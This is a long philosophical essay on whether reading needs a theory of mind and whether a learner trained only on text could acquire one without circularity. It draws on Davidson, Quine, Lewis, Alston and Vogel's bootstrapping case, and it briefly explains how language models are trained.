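# Whether reading what people write requires a theory of mind, and whether a learner can get one from text without circularity

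## The problem of learning about people from what they write

A theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to explain and predict what they do and say. Many theorists of communication hold that people also rely on it to understand sentences. If they are right, a learner with nothing but text faces a circularity, because it would have to learn how people think from what they wrote, but could not understand what they wrote without already knowing how people think. This is primarily a problem in the philosophy of language and in epistemology, the theory of knowledge. It also bears on language models, the programs behind chatbots, because they learn mostly from text.

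Suppose a walker comes across three notes on a tree beside a river path, each in different handwriting:

- "The bridge is closed."
- "Tom says the bridge is closed."
- "Sure, the bridge is closed, and I am the Pope."

The same four words occur in all three, and the walker wants to know whether to turn back.

Knowing English is not enough to tell which bridge the writer of the plain note meant, whether "closed" applies to people on foot or only to lorries, or whether the note is still true this afternoon. The walker works these out by considering what someone who stuck a note on this particular tree would have wanted passers-by to know. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) repeats an example from the philosopher J. L. Austin, the single word "BULL" on a fence in a large field. The reader has to work out that the word warns of an animal and that the animal lives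 on the other side of the fence. Even if the walker understands the note, it may be false. According to *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010), a reliable informant is both competent and benevolent, meaning that she has genuine information and intends to share it. A farmer who is sick of hikers may know that the bridge is open and still write that it is closed.

With the Tom note, the walker has two people to assess. The writer claims only that Tom said something, so Tom could be wrong, or the writer could have misheard him. The writer may have mentioned Tom because he is the warden and his name adds weight, or because the writer doubts the claim and would rather not vouch for it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson proposed that "Galileo said that the Earth moves" is really two utterances, "Galileo said that" and "The Earth moves", with "that" pointing to the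 second (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Donald Davidson*). Someone can report Galileo in this way and still think that the Earth stands still.

The writer of the Pope note means that the bridge is open, or at least that only a fool would think otherwise. To understand this, the walker needs to know that the writer is not the Pope, that the writer expects readers to know this, and that people mock a claim by setting it next to an absurd one. A reader who took everyone at their word would form two false beliefs. A reader who knew only that people sometimes write falsehoods might take the writer for a liar, but this writer, unlike a liar, wants readers to notice the falsehood. Sperber and Wilson, in *Pragmatics, Modularity and Mind-reading*, report a well-established correlation between understanding irony and second-order mind-reading, which is the ability to think about what one person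 thinks of another person's thoughts.

Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term "theory of mind" in work on chimpanzees. They called a system for inferring mental states a theory because nobody can observe those states directly and because the system can be used to predict behaviour. Having a theory of mind doesn't require being able to state it. Interpretation here means assigning meaning to words, and beliefs and intentions to whoever produced them. Testimony is a statement that a speaker or writer offers as true and from which someone else may form a belief.

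Philosophers disagree about what counts as testimony, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* records. C. A. J. Coady requires that the speaker have some relevant competence and address people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Elizabeth Fricker sets no such restrictions. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes what a speaker intends to convey from what a hearer reasonably takes the speaker to convey, so a historian could treat a diary as testimony even if the diarist meant to inform nobody.

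Understanding a statement is different from believing it. Sperber and colleagues point out that a hearer who rejects a statement may still learn something about the speaker. The walker who disbelieves all three notes learns nothing about the bridge, but does learn a little about the kind of people who leave such notes. A learner trying to acquire a theory of mind is looking for this information about people.

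### What "presupposes" can mean

The claim that reading presupposes a theory of mind can be a claim about psychology, about justification, or about what meaning is.

As a psychological claim, the view that reading requires a theory of mind means that readers use one while they read. Sperber and Wilson defend this claim for human beings. They describe interpretation as mind-reading from start to finish, carried out quickly and unconsciously by a specialised mechanism rather than through explicit reasoning. Their evidence includes autism, which impairs both general mind-reading and non-verbal communication, and a link between word learning and success at false-belief tasks, which test whether a child understands that someone else can believe something untrue. These findings are about people, so they leave open whether another creature or a machine could read by different means.

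The evidential claim is that readers need some knowledge of people to be *justified* in believing what they read. In an example from Lackey, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, visitors from another planet drop a notebook written in what looks like English. According to the notebook, hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt or trust this, since nobody knows whether these beings keep diaries, write fiction, or use the word "tiger" as we do. Many philosophers conclude that believing the notebook would be irrational. Reductionists about testimony go further and require that trust ultimately rest on perception, memory and inference. A gullible reader could believe the notebook anyway, so a person can read without meeting the evidential demand.

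The constitutive claim is that words would have no meaning without minds behind them. If frost happened to crack the tree's bark into the letters "BRIDGE CLOSED", the cracks would mean nothing, even though the walker could read the words. Davidson held a strong version of this claim. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that someone must be rational to speak a language at all, and that if an interpreter finds too little consistency in someone's behaviour, there is nothing to interpret. But his account doesn't commit him to any view of what goes on in interpreters' heads, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*. The constitutive claim could therefore be true even if readers relied entirely on habit.

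### The circle

The difficulty for a learner with only text can now take the form of an argument.

1. Learning from text requires interpreting it.
2. Interpreting text requires knowing how people think and speak.
3. A text-only learner can get that knowledge only from text.
4. Getting it from text requires interpreting text already.

Therefore a text-only learner cannot begin.

Premise 4 mostly repeats premise 1, applied to people. It adds the word "already", which puts interpretation before the knowledge that interpretation needs.

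The argument also works only if "requires" keeps one sense throughout. If the requirement is psychological, no such learner could ever start. If it is evidential, the learner might pick up any number of true beliefs about people but could justify none of them. A constitutive requirement does not easily produce either obstacle. Words might depend on minds for their meaning without every learner having to know about minds first, just as water consists of hydrogen and oxygen but people recognised it long before they had chemistry.

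This circle contains two older ones. Davidson's is about meaning. An interpreter can't tell what a speaker's words mean without knowing what the speaker believes, or what the speaker believes without knowing what the words mean. Coady's is about trust. I may ask Bill whether Alice tells the truth, and Carly whether Bill does, but then I may have nobody left to ask about Carly except Alice. Knowing "how people think and speak", in premise 2, includes knowing what writers mean, whether they are sincere and how often they are right, so a learner who has only text faces both circles together. Unlike Coady's hearer, that learner can't check even a few things in person.

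Someone who denies premise 1 has to treat text as a trace, the way a tracker treats footprints. They can count which words occur together in a pile of notes without taking a view about what anybody meant. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, compare a vocabulary to a shared codebook in which each word is an index. On their account, text contains the indices and the relations among them, while the content comes from the receiver's own senses. The denier then has to explain how regularities among words turn into knowledge about bridges or people, a step researchers have argued about for more than thirty years.

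Rejecting premise 2 means finding a way to interpret that needs no knowledge of minds. The obvious candidate is decoding. Sperber and Wilson give the example of a bee that learns the direction and distance of nectar from another bee's dance, without thinking about the other bee's intentions. If written English were a code of that sort, a reader would only need to learn the code. But English leaves a lot open, and even "now" may mean this second or this year. So anyone who rejects premise 2 has to add more and more rules to the code, perhaps even a rule that "and I am the Pope" reverses whatever comes before it. A similar argument can be made about belief. Ruth Millikan, as summarised by Sperber and colleagues, treats testimony as perception by proxy, a direct source of knowledge that needs supporting inference no more than eyesight does.

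Premise 3 fails if the learner starts with some built-in knowledge or bias. Sperber and Wilson find it reasonable to assume that many specialised mental mechanisms have a strong genetic component, and they count mind-reading among the best-evidenced cases. An engineer could try to build an equivalent into an artificial learner. Bisk and colleagues thought neural networks were unlikely ever to posit people, events and causes reliably without a built-in bias towards doing so. It is unclear how much must be built in. The learner could still get most of its theory of mind from text if it needs only a mild preference for simple explanations, but if it must start with a detailed picture of human psychology, it does not get its theory of mind from text at all.

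Someone who denies premise 4 is rejecting the word "already". Davidson's interpreter guesses at a few meanings, uses them to attribute beliefs, corrects the meanings in light of those beliefs, and repeats this until both are stable, so neither has to come first. The process starts with the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should take speakers to be mostly right and mostly rational. But Davidson's interpreter also sees what prompts the speaker's words, such as the rabbit that prompts "Gavagai!" in the standard example. Anyone who uses this argument to defend a text-only learner has to show that the process still reaches a stable answer, and the right one, when the learner can't see what speakers are responding to.

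### Three kinds of learner

How hard the circularity is to escape depends on what the learner has besides text. Bisk and colleagues sort learners into five "world scopes": a curated corpus, the internet, perception, physical action, and social life. Three kinds of learner are enough to analyze the circularity.

A text-only learner has no evidence besides written text, so all it can do is compare the three notes with each other and with a million others.

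A learner with text and perception can look at the bridge. A barrier across it, or a family walking over it, is external evidence, meaning evidence about the world or the speaker that does not have to be read as a statement. Premise 3 does not describe this learner. The learner can check whether writers are right, and can learn what "closed" means by seeing what closed things have in common, but it has to wait for the evidence to appear.

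A learner that can also converse can get the missing information from other people. It can ask "Which bridge?", or repeat the Pope joke to someone and see whether they laugh. Bisk and colleagues consider this difference very important. They argue that a toddler who tries out "You're so lame!" learns what the word does from its effect on other people, and that no amount of overheard speech would replace the experiment. Physical action, the scope they place between perception and social life, matters more for questions such as whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee.

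They sum up their case in an old classroom line, "You can't learn language from the radio", and extend it to the internet. In 2020 they also made a more specific prediction, that training on text would do little to make a model guess at mental states because, they argued, such guessing is not an *efficient* way to predict words better. The circle is meant to show that a text-only learner could not acquire a theory of mind, whereas this prediction is about what training rewards, and experiments can test it.

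No human learns only from text. Children see and talk for years before they read. People born blind come somewhat closer in one respect, because they learn what animals look like from language. Xie and Alanwar report that this knowledge agrees with that of sighted people on most dimensions and differs on colour. But blind people also touch, hear and converse, so their case shows only what language can make up for when one sense is missing. Only machines come close to learning from text alone.

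### How a language model learns

A language model is a program trained to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. Developers first cut the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given "The bridge is", the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. If that token is "closed", a probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.6, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the penalty across the whole collection of text. This first phase is called pretraining, and the statistical principle behind it is called *maximum likelihood*. According to *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*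 (2026), large-scale pretraining of this kind established the basis for broadly capable language models.

*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) gives 5.9 trillion tokens as the pretraining data for OLMo 2 and Olmo 3, two model families from the Allen Institute for AI. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of twenty. Tokens are a little shorter than words, but the models' training data is still at least thousands of times larger. The penalty in training depends only on which token came next. Sentences aren't labeled as true, sincere or joking, so all three notes about the bridge could be included side by side.

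Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text a user gives it. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of texts, and usually add other kinds of feedback. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists a typical current sequence. After pretraining, the model goes through a further stage of general training and an extension to longer documents. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of the responses the developers want, and preference optimisation trains it on pairs of responses with one marked as better. Finally, in reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Much recent progress comes from these later stages, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an account of an international scientific review.

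The distinction between base and fine-tuned models matters for any experiment on what text can teach. A base model trained without images is about as close to a text-only learner as anything that exists. A fine-tuned model is further off. If it is trained on records of which answers people preferred, it gets information about people that it does not have to read as a statement, which is arguably a limited form of external evidence. When a chatbot passes a test of theory of mind, the ability may therefore come from pretraining or from what its developers did afterwards. Comparing the chatbot with its base model helps to identify the source, but only where the developers have released both. The Allen Institute released base, instruction-following and "thinking" versions of its models with *Olmo 3* (2025), and noted there that Qwen 3 32B, a competitor of about the same strength, had no released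 base model.

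## When circular reasoning is a fault and when it is not

Whether the circle stops a text-only learner depends on what kind of circle it is. An argument is circular when it assumes what it is supposed to prove, and such an argument proves nothing. Reading is also called circular because a reader uses a sentence to understand the page and the page to understand the sentence, but everyone who reads does this.

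### The hermeneutic circle

Suppose an old letter contains the words "She went down within the hour. All hands survived." "She" could be a climber or a ship, and "hands" could be farm workers or sailors. A reader who thinks "she" is a ship will take "hands" to mean sailors, but the word "hands" probably suggested a ship to begin with.

Scholars of hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, call this the hermeneutic circle. Mantzavinos, in *Hermeneutics*, traces it to the philologist Friedrich Ast, who wrote in 1808 that a reader finds the spirit of the whole through its parts and grasps the parts through the whole. Friedrich Schleiermacher adopted this principle in an 1829 lecture. Charles Taylor later drew the uncomfortable conclusion that a reader's grounds for one reading "can only be other readings". Wilhelm Dilthey had argued that human actions differ in kind from natural events because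 they have meaning, so the humanities need their own method, which he called understanding. According to Mantzavinos, the circle became the main argument for separating the humanities from the natural sciences in this way.

Inwood (1998), in *Hermeneutics*, distinguishes the circle of part and whole from a second circle, which he credits to Martin Heidegger and which concerns the assumptions readers bring to a text. In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger considered the objection that this circle is vicious by the elementary rules of logic, because a proof may not presuppose what it sets out to establish, yet an interpreter must already understand something of the thing to be interpreted. He thought this objection misunderstood what understanding is. In his view, interpreters can't get out of the circle, and their task is to enter it "in the right way", by working out their prior assumptions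 from the things themselves and not from "fancies and popular conceptions". Hans-Georg Gadamer described the same process in reading, where a reader projects a meaning for the whole text as soon as some meaning emerges, and then keeps revising it. He thought that no one could read without prior understanding, and that even a reader who has finished and understood the text is still inside the circle.

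Other philosophers think the hermeneutic circle is much less significant. Mantzavinos, in *What Kind of Problem is the Hermeneutic Circle?*, points out that the reader of the letter neither deduces a claim from itself nor defines a word in terms of itself, so there is no circle in the logician's sense. Stegmüller compared the interpretation of a medieval love song by Walther von der Vogelweide with the study of a quasar, 3C 273. Literary scholars and astronomers both had trouble separating the facts from the background knowledge they used to describe them. He concluded that the difficulty isn't peculiar to the humanities, and that researchers in any field deal with it by agreeing, through critical discussion, on what to count as fact when testing a particular hypothesis. Gadamer replied that he had never meant the circle as a claim about scientific proof, only as a "logical metaphor", a phrase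 that Mantzavinos finds completely unclear.

Dagfinn Føllesdal, Lars Walløe and Jon Elster also treat the circle as a problem of method, which they think comes up when someone has to justify an interpretation. Mantzavinos treats it as a fact about psychology and places it earlier, when a reader is still looking for an interpretation to test. On this account, fluent readers don't usually notice any circle, because reading is an automatic skill. People asked to name the ink colour of the word "blue" printed in red, for example, tend to read the word instead. Readers start searching consciously, moving between part and whole, only when the automatic process fails.

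Once the reader has a hypothesis, they can test it as they would any other. If "she" is a ship, the rest of the letter might mention a captain or a reef. If it describes ropes and a summit instead, the hypothesis was wrong. Mantzavinos also allows evidence from the author's other works, from biography and from word frequency. Such testing is a good answer to the worry that interpretation is arbitrary, because the rest of the letter can contradict a hypothesis. It is a weaker answer to Taylor, because every check requires more interpretation, including of words like "summit".

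### Letting a source vouch for itself

"The bridge is closed, therefore the bridge is closed" is a valid argument, since its premise can't be true while its conclusion is false, but it is useless because anyone entitled to the premise already had the conclusion. Alston's *Epistemic Circularity* (1986) calls this *logical circularity* and contrasts it with a less obvious kind, *epistemic circularity*, in which someone defends the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* retells an example from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, that it would be ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him, since he would say yes either way.

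Alston's example is sense perception. An investigator collects a large sample of beliefs that people formed by looking and listening, finds that 97 per cent of them were true, and concludes that perception is reliable. The conclusion is not among the premises. But to check someone's belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, the investigator has to look out of the window, or at least at a photograph, and so relies on perception in practice, perhaps without ever stating the assumption. This dependence comes from the human situation and not from the form of the argument, since a creature that could detect goldfinches without using its senses could put forward the same premises without circularity.

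Alston nevertheless thinks the argument can justify its conclusion. Suppose that seeming to see a goldfinch justifies believing that one is there, as long as there is no particular reason for doubt. The investigator then has justified premises before having any justified view about perception in general, and can reason from them to such a view. Someone might object that the investigator also needs a justified belief that such experiences are reliable. Alston replies that the same demand would then apply to the experience and that belief together, and so on without end. He grants that the argument can't persuade anyone who refuses to rely on perception even in practice.

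A real weakness of this defence is that it could be given for so many sources. Alston himself later observed that if crystal gazing is reliable, a crystal gazer can use its track record to show that it is. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* takes up Alston's remarks on the limits of such arguments and concludes that his position has more serious drawbacks than he thought. Someone who wants to know whether to trust crystal balls wants a procedure that distinguishes good sources from bad ones.

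### The petrol gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver called Roxanne, whose petrol gauge is reliable, although she has no evidence either way. Titelbaum sets out her reasoning in *Tell Me You Love Me*. She sees that the gauge reads "full" and, trusting it, believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she concludes that the gauge was right this time. After doing this on many days, she infers that the gauge is always right and therefore reliable.

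Suppose the gauge reads 30 litres on Monday, 20 on Tuesday and 10 on Wednesday. Roxanne records three readings, three matching beliefs about the tank and three successes. If the gauge always read ten litres too high, the tank would have held 20 litres, then 10, then none, but her record would be the same.

Vogel used the case against *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so under reliabilism each of her beliefs is justified, and apparently her conclusion is too. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping. Doubts about generalising from a sample don't remove the problem. If Roxanne knew that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could conclude from a single reading that it was always right.

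Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects every theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before they know that it is reliable. Requiring them to know this first is the obvious remedy, but it creates a circle. People usually find out that a source is reliable by learning that some of what it delivers is true, and under the new rule nobody can learn that from any source without first knowing that it is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies this as the ancient problem of the criterion, which sceptics used to argue that nobody knows anything. A text-only learner faces a circle of the same form, in which each piece of knowledge has to come before the other.

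James Van Cleve concluded that any theory that rules out bootstrapping is open to scepticism. Philosophers still disagree about this. *Proper bootstrapping* (Douven and Kelp, 2013) argues that a few modest restrictions block Roxanne's reasoning but still allow some similar reasoning. *Perfect‐Recall and Bootstrapping Reasoning* (Michael Cohen, 2025) traces one defect in bootstrapping to a misused assumption about what reasoners remember.

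Titelbaum's diagnosis is the most useful one for the problem of reading, because it doesn't depend on settling what knowledge is. He appeals to an old idea: "If an investigation can't undermine a conclusion, it can't support it either." Roxanne can work out before she starts that every reading will count as a success. Titelbaum calls an inquiry "no-lose" if three things hold:

- At the start, the investigator has no justification for the claim.
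- She knows in advance that the inquiry will not justify rejecting it.
- She knows that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it.

He thinks that a correct theory of justification would not allow such an inquiry, except in some odd cases, such as those involving memory loss. He gives the example of a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that his new jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to tell true stories of his conquests if he has any, and otherwise to invent convincing ones. The king hears many stories that evening but learns nothing from them about whether the rumour is true.

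The test for any procedure that looks circular is whether, as far as the investigator knows beforehand, it could come out against the assumption. Someone who drills directly above an oil field is bound to find oil, but if they don't know the field is there, they can't rule out a dry well beforehand, so finding oil is good evidence.

Some circular procedures pass this test. In Titelbaum's version, Roxanne's brother drives the car or partly fills the tank every day before she looks. Without that detail, the readings might expose a bad gauge. If the car stayed in a locked garage and the gauge read full at breakfast, empty at noon and full in the evening, she would know something was wrong without a dipstick. Alvin Goldman similarly argued that if eyesight were wrong at random, it would produce many contradictory beliefs and people would notice. But a gauge that always reads ten litres too high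 still falls by five litres when the car burns five litres, just as an accurate one does. Checking a source against itself can therefore expose erratic errors but miss constant ones. The same limit applies when someone estimates how reliable several writers are from how often they agree, because writers who share a mistake agree about it.

### Two unknowns that depend on each other

Suppose a historian finds a village shop's account book and wants to know what bread and milk cost. One entry reads "1 loaf, 1 jug of milk: 10 pence". To work out the price of either item from this entry, the historian needs the price of the other. If finding each price required already knowing the other, nobody could ever find either.

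Another entry reads "3 loaves, 1 jug of milk: 22 pence". The second purchase included two more loaves and cost 12 pence more, so a loaf cost 6 pence and a jug 4. This is *joint inference*, which means estimating several unknowns together from the same data without assuming any of them in advance. The philosopher Tomoji Shogenji uses a related argument to answer the charge that trust in testimony is circular.

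The historian could also start from a guess and correct it. If the guess is 1 penny for a jug, the second entry makes a loaf 7 pence, and the first entry then makes a jug 3 pence. Another round gives about 6.33 for a loaf and 3.67 for a jug, and further rounds approach 6 and 4. A first guess of 10 pence for a jug leads to the same prices. But if the historian uses the entries in the opposite order, a first guess of 1 penny gives 9 pence for a loaf and then minus 5 for a jug, and each further round moves further from the right prices. So a learner with the wrong method of correction may fail to reach an answer that the evidence contains.

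With only the first entry, the historian cannot work out the prices. A loaf might cost 6 pence and a jug 4, or 9 and 1, or any other pair that adds up to 10, whereas the two entries together allow only one pair. Guessing and correcting still gives a stable result, but the result depends on the guess. If the historian guesses 1 penny for a jug, a loaf must cost 9 pence, which makes a jug 1 penny again, and any other guess would also come back unchanged. A stable result is therefore not enough to show that the prices are right. A thousand copies of the entry would add no information, and neither would "2 loaves, 2 jugs of milk: 20 pence", because it is the same entry doubled.

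The test is whether the evidence fixes one answer or leaves several. Statisticians call an unknown quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would fix it uniquely. The prices of a loaf and a jug are identifiable if purchases combine them in varying proportions, but not if purchases always pair one loaf with one jug.

A procedure can pass this test and still fail the one that Roxanne fails. The historian can work out both prices from two entries only by assuming that prices stayed the same. The two entries barely test that assumption, because almost any two totals would have produced some pair of prices. A third entry can test it further. If prices stayed the same, two loaves and three jugs should cost 24 pence, so if the book records 30, either a price changed or the shopkeeper made a mistake.

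Texts, too, can leave several answers open. If the old letter supports the hypothesis that a ship sank, then by the usual rules of confirmation it also supports the hypothesis that a ship sank and the captain secretly hated the sea. Mantzavinos discusses this problem and rejects Oliver Scholz's suggestion that interpreters should accept whichever hypothesis best explains the evidence, because he sees no general agreement about what makes an explanation best. He relies instead on critical discussion among interpreters. Discussion may well lead them to drop the claim about the captain, but it can't supply evidence that none of them has.

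Davidson's circle of belief and meaning also has two unknowns. Arruda (2005), in *Verdade, interpretação e objetividade em Donald Davidson*, quotes him on an interpreter who knows only that a speaker has made an honest utterance. That interpreter is like the historian with a single entry, and hearing the same speaker repeat the sentence would not help.

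## Belief and meaning as two unknowns

A woman looks out of the window and says "It is raining," partly because she believes it is raining and partly because that is what those words mean in her language. If she says it when the sky is clear, someone who doesn't know her language can't tell whether she has mistaken a garden sprinkler for rain or whether "raining" is her word for sunshine.

Davidson argued in *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974) that someone who doesn't yet understand a language can't know in detail what its speakers believe and intend. He concluded that a theory of what their sentences mean has to specify some of their beliefs at the same time.

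### Quine's linguist

Davidson developed the problem from the work of his teacher, W. V. O. Quine. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) imagined a linguist who has to translate the language of an uncontacted people without an interpreter or a related language to help. He called this radical translation. The linguist can observe only the speakers' behavior and what happens around them. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a first guess.

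To test the guess, the linguist has to ask "Gavagai?" in various situations and note whether the speaker agrees. Listening alone would not show how the meanings of different sentences are related. Suppose three sentences of the language mean "Animal", "White" and "Rabbit". A speaker who sees a white rabbit will volunteer only one of them, so a linguist who only listens ends up with three separate lists of occasions and never finds out that every rabbit counts as an animal. At first, the linguist also has to guess which answers mean "yes" and "no". If the answers are always "Evet" or "Yok", the linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him and see which answer usually follows. That answer probably means "yes", though the linguist may have to drop the idea if all the later work goes badly.

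The rabbit must also be what prompts the answer. If a sentence means that someone is away tracking a giraffe, a speaker may agree to it all day, whatever he sees. So the linguist asks the question, shows the speaker something, and asks again. If the answer changes from no to yes, what the speaker saw made the difference. Quine defined the *stimulus meaning* of a sentence as the class of stimulations that would prompt a speaker to agree to it, together with the class that would prompt him to disagree. He referred to stimulations rather than rabbits because a good enough fake rabbit would prompt the same answer.

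"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have the same stimulus meaning, but so do "Gavagai" and "Undetached rabbit part", since anyone who sees a rabbit also sees parts of one. The linguist can't settle which translation is right by pointing to the ear and then to the foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one, because the linguist has to translate "is the same as" too. If that phrase means "is part of the same rabbit as", a yes fits the rabbit-part translation just as well. According to Quine, a linguist who settles on whole rabbits assumes that the speaker is enough like us to have a short word for rabbits and none for their parts.

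Quine concluded that translation manuals could contradict one another and still all fit everything speakers are disposed to say. He called this the indeterminacy of translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a broader argument he later gave for it. Two linguists may agree on how to translate every sentence about what speakers can see, yet attribute different theories of unseen things to them, as long as both theories lead to the same observations. Noam Chomsky objected that evidence in science always leaves room for several theories, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that even a complete theory of nature would leave the choice of translation open, so there was no fact for the linguist to get right.

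Quine's reply depends on his view that only observable behaviour matters to meaning. Anyone who thinks that what happens inside speakers also matters can accept the rabbit example and still believe that "gavagai" means something definite. Critics such as Simon Blackburn and John Searle add that, if Quine were right, people would not know what they mean by their own words. Quine accepted that translation works in practice. He thought translators choose between rival manuals for practical reasons, by treating speakers as rational people who, like themselves, believe in rabbits.

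### Davidson's interpreter

Davidson required a theory that starts from the words of a language and derives, for every sentence, the condition under which it is true. A list of matched sentences would not be enough, because people with finite minds understand sentences they have never met before. A theory for German would have to entail that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a difficulty. Because grass is green, it is also correct that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green. Davidson answered that these statements have to follow from what the individual words mean. An interpreter who took "Schnee" to mean grass would soon meet German speakers who point at snow and say "Das ist Schnee!"

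He called the task of building such a theory from nothing radical interpretation, the title of *Radical Interpretation* (1973). In outline, the interpreter does four things:

1. Note which sentences a speaker holds true, and in what circumstances. Davidson thought an interpreter could often tell that someone accepts a sentence without knowing what it means.
2. Assume that the speaker is mostly right, so that the circumstances that go with a sentence are probably the ones that make it true.
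3. Find meanings for the words that give the sentences those truth conditions.
4. Where these meanings make an accepted sentence false, either change the meanings or conclude that the speaker has a false belief, and then go through the evidence again.

Suppose an interpreter spends a day with a villager and writes down four of her remarks.

| Remark | What the interpreter sees |
|---|---|
| "Miro dol." | A goat asleep by the path |
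| "Miro kep." | A goat eating by the path |
| "Sana dol." | A dog asleep on a doorstep |
| "Sana kep." | A goat eating on a distant hillside at dusk |

If the first three remarks are true, the simplest guess is that "miro" means goat, "sana" dog, "dol" sleeping and "kep" eating. The fourth remark then means that a dog is eating, which is false. The interpreter could instead take "sana" to mean "animal", which makes all four remarks true. The next morning he points to a sleeping goat and asks "Sana dol?" The villager says no, so "sana" doesn't mean "animal".

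He could still make all her answers true by supposing that "sana" means "dog, or goat a long way off at dusk". If charity only meant maximizing the number of true answers, he should prefer this reading, which makes five true instead of four. But it complicates the language to make one more answer true, and he might have made the same mistake himself in that light. So he keeps "dog" and concludes that she took the goat for a dog. He has learned what four words mean and that she had one false belief, without assuming any of this in advance.

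The result is still uncertain, and taking the villager up the hill wouldn't settle it, because she would say "Miro kep" up close on either reading. Suppose she picks up a bone before setting off, then puts it in her pocket when she reaches the animal. That makes sense if she expected a dog, and very little sense if she knew all along that it was a goat. Her actions therefore help us choose between two readings that her remarks and surroundings left open.

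### Lewis's Karl

David Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, gave this kind of evidence a much larger role. Lewis supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl: how he moves, what light and sound reach him, the state of every particle in his body, his physical history, and what would have caused what. He asks how these facts determine Karl's beliefs and desires as expressed in our language, the same beliefs and desires as expressed in his, and what his sentences mean.

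Nobody could carry out this investigation, and Lewis did not intend anyone to. He writes that he is "not really asking how we could determine these facts", and that the question is how the physical facts determine the others. He uses the all-knowing interpreter only to make this question vivid. A real interpreter would face the same problems with limited evidence, memory and time. Even if Lewis succeeded completely, it would therefore remain open whether anyone could learn a language this way.

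Lewis's answer is that Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings are whatever best fits six constraints, all of which he takes from common-sense ideas about people:

- Charity: Karl should come out believing and desiring what he ought to, in our opinion. A better version allows for his life so far, and gives him the errors that we would have made with his evidence and training.
- Rationalization: his beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, he should have beliefs and desires that make raising it a good idea.
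- Truthfulness: Karl and the people he talks to should share a convention of speaking truly. If some word means that a lion is present, Karl wants to say it only when there is one, believes there is one when others say it, and expects the same of them.
- Generativity: a finite and preferably simple set of rules should give the truth conditions of all his sentences.
- Manifestation: unless he has a reason to deceive or to keep a secret, the sentences he is disposed to say should express what he believes.
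- The triangle principle: he should have the same beliefs and desires whether we state them in his language or in ours.

Davidson's problem is one part of Lewis's. The task is to work out, from the sentences Karl accepts, what they mean and what he believes, both expressed in our terms and subject to charity, generativity and the triangle principle. Lewis sketched a larger method that includes this task. The interpreter guesses Karl's beliefs by charity, uses the guess to rule out occasions when Karl has a reason to lie, and assumes that he accepts what he says on the remaining occasions. The interpreter then solves Davidson's problem, uses Karl's actions to correct the desires attributed to him, and checks whether these results would change which remarks seemed honest. If they would, the interpreter repeats the process.

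Lewis doubted that this was good enough, because it makes little use of language as a social practice and doesn't use what people do to check what they believe. He suspected that Davidson's part of the problem, taken alone, might be "severely indeterminate". He preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires first, from everything Karl does and everything that has happened to him, treating speech as one more kind of behaviour, and then work out meanings. In the village, this would mean first concluding from the bone and the dim light that the woman expected a dog, and only then asking what "sana" means.

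Lewis (1983) later decided, in *Philosophical Papers*, that he had been wrong to consider Karl alone. He compared Karl to a mass-produced calculator. If a certain hardware state generally means, in that model, that a particular number is in register 17, then a defective calculator in that state also has that number in register 17, even if the state does nothing useful there. Similarly, Karl may want to be famous even though nothing in his behaviour suggests it, because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most human beings. To interpret one person, an interpreter therefore needs facts about other people, including what they would do in circumstances that never arise.

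### What kind of rule charity is

Davidson's whole procedure for radical interpretation depends on step 2, in which the interpreter assumes that speakers are mostly right. This assumption, called charity, can't be an ordinary empirical finding, because someone would have to interpret many people to establish it, and they couldn't begin without already assuming it.

The principle of charity could be a rule of method that helps an interpreter get started. Quine used it roughly this way, as a maxim for choosing among translation manuals when no fact decides between them. Such a rule needs no proof, but for the same reason it doesn't guarantee that the resulting interpretation is correct.

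Davidson made the stronger claim that charity is a condition of having beliefs and a language at all. The villager can mistake a goat for a dog only because she has many true beliefs about dogs, such as that they are animals and like bones. If an interpreter attributed few of these beliefs to her, it would no longer be clear that her mistake was about dogs. On this view, an interpretation that made her wrong about nearly everything would be a bad interpretation rather than evidence that she was very confused.

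Lewis holds that, by definition, a system of states counts as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings only if it more or less conforms to the constraints. That human beings have such a system is an empirical claim, which Lewis thinks is so well confirmed that people take it for granted. Someone could satisfy the definition and still believe many false things, since his version of charity allows for misleading evidence.

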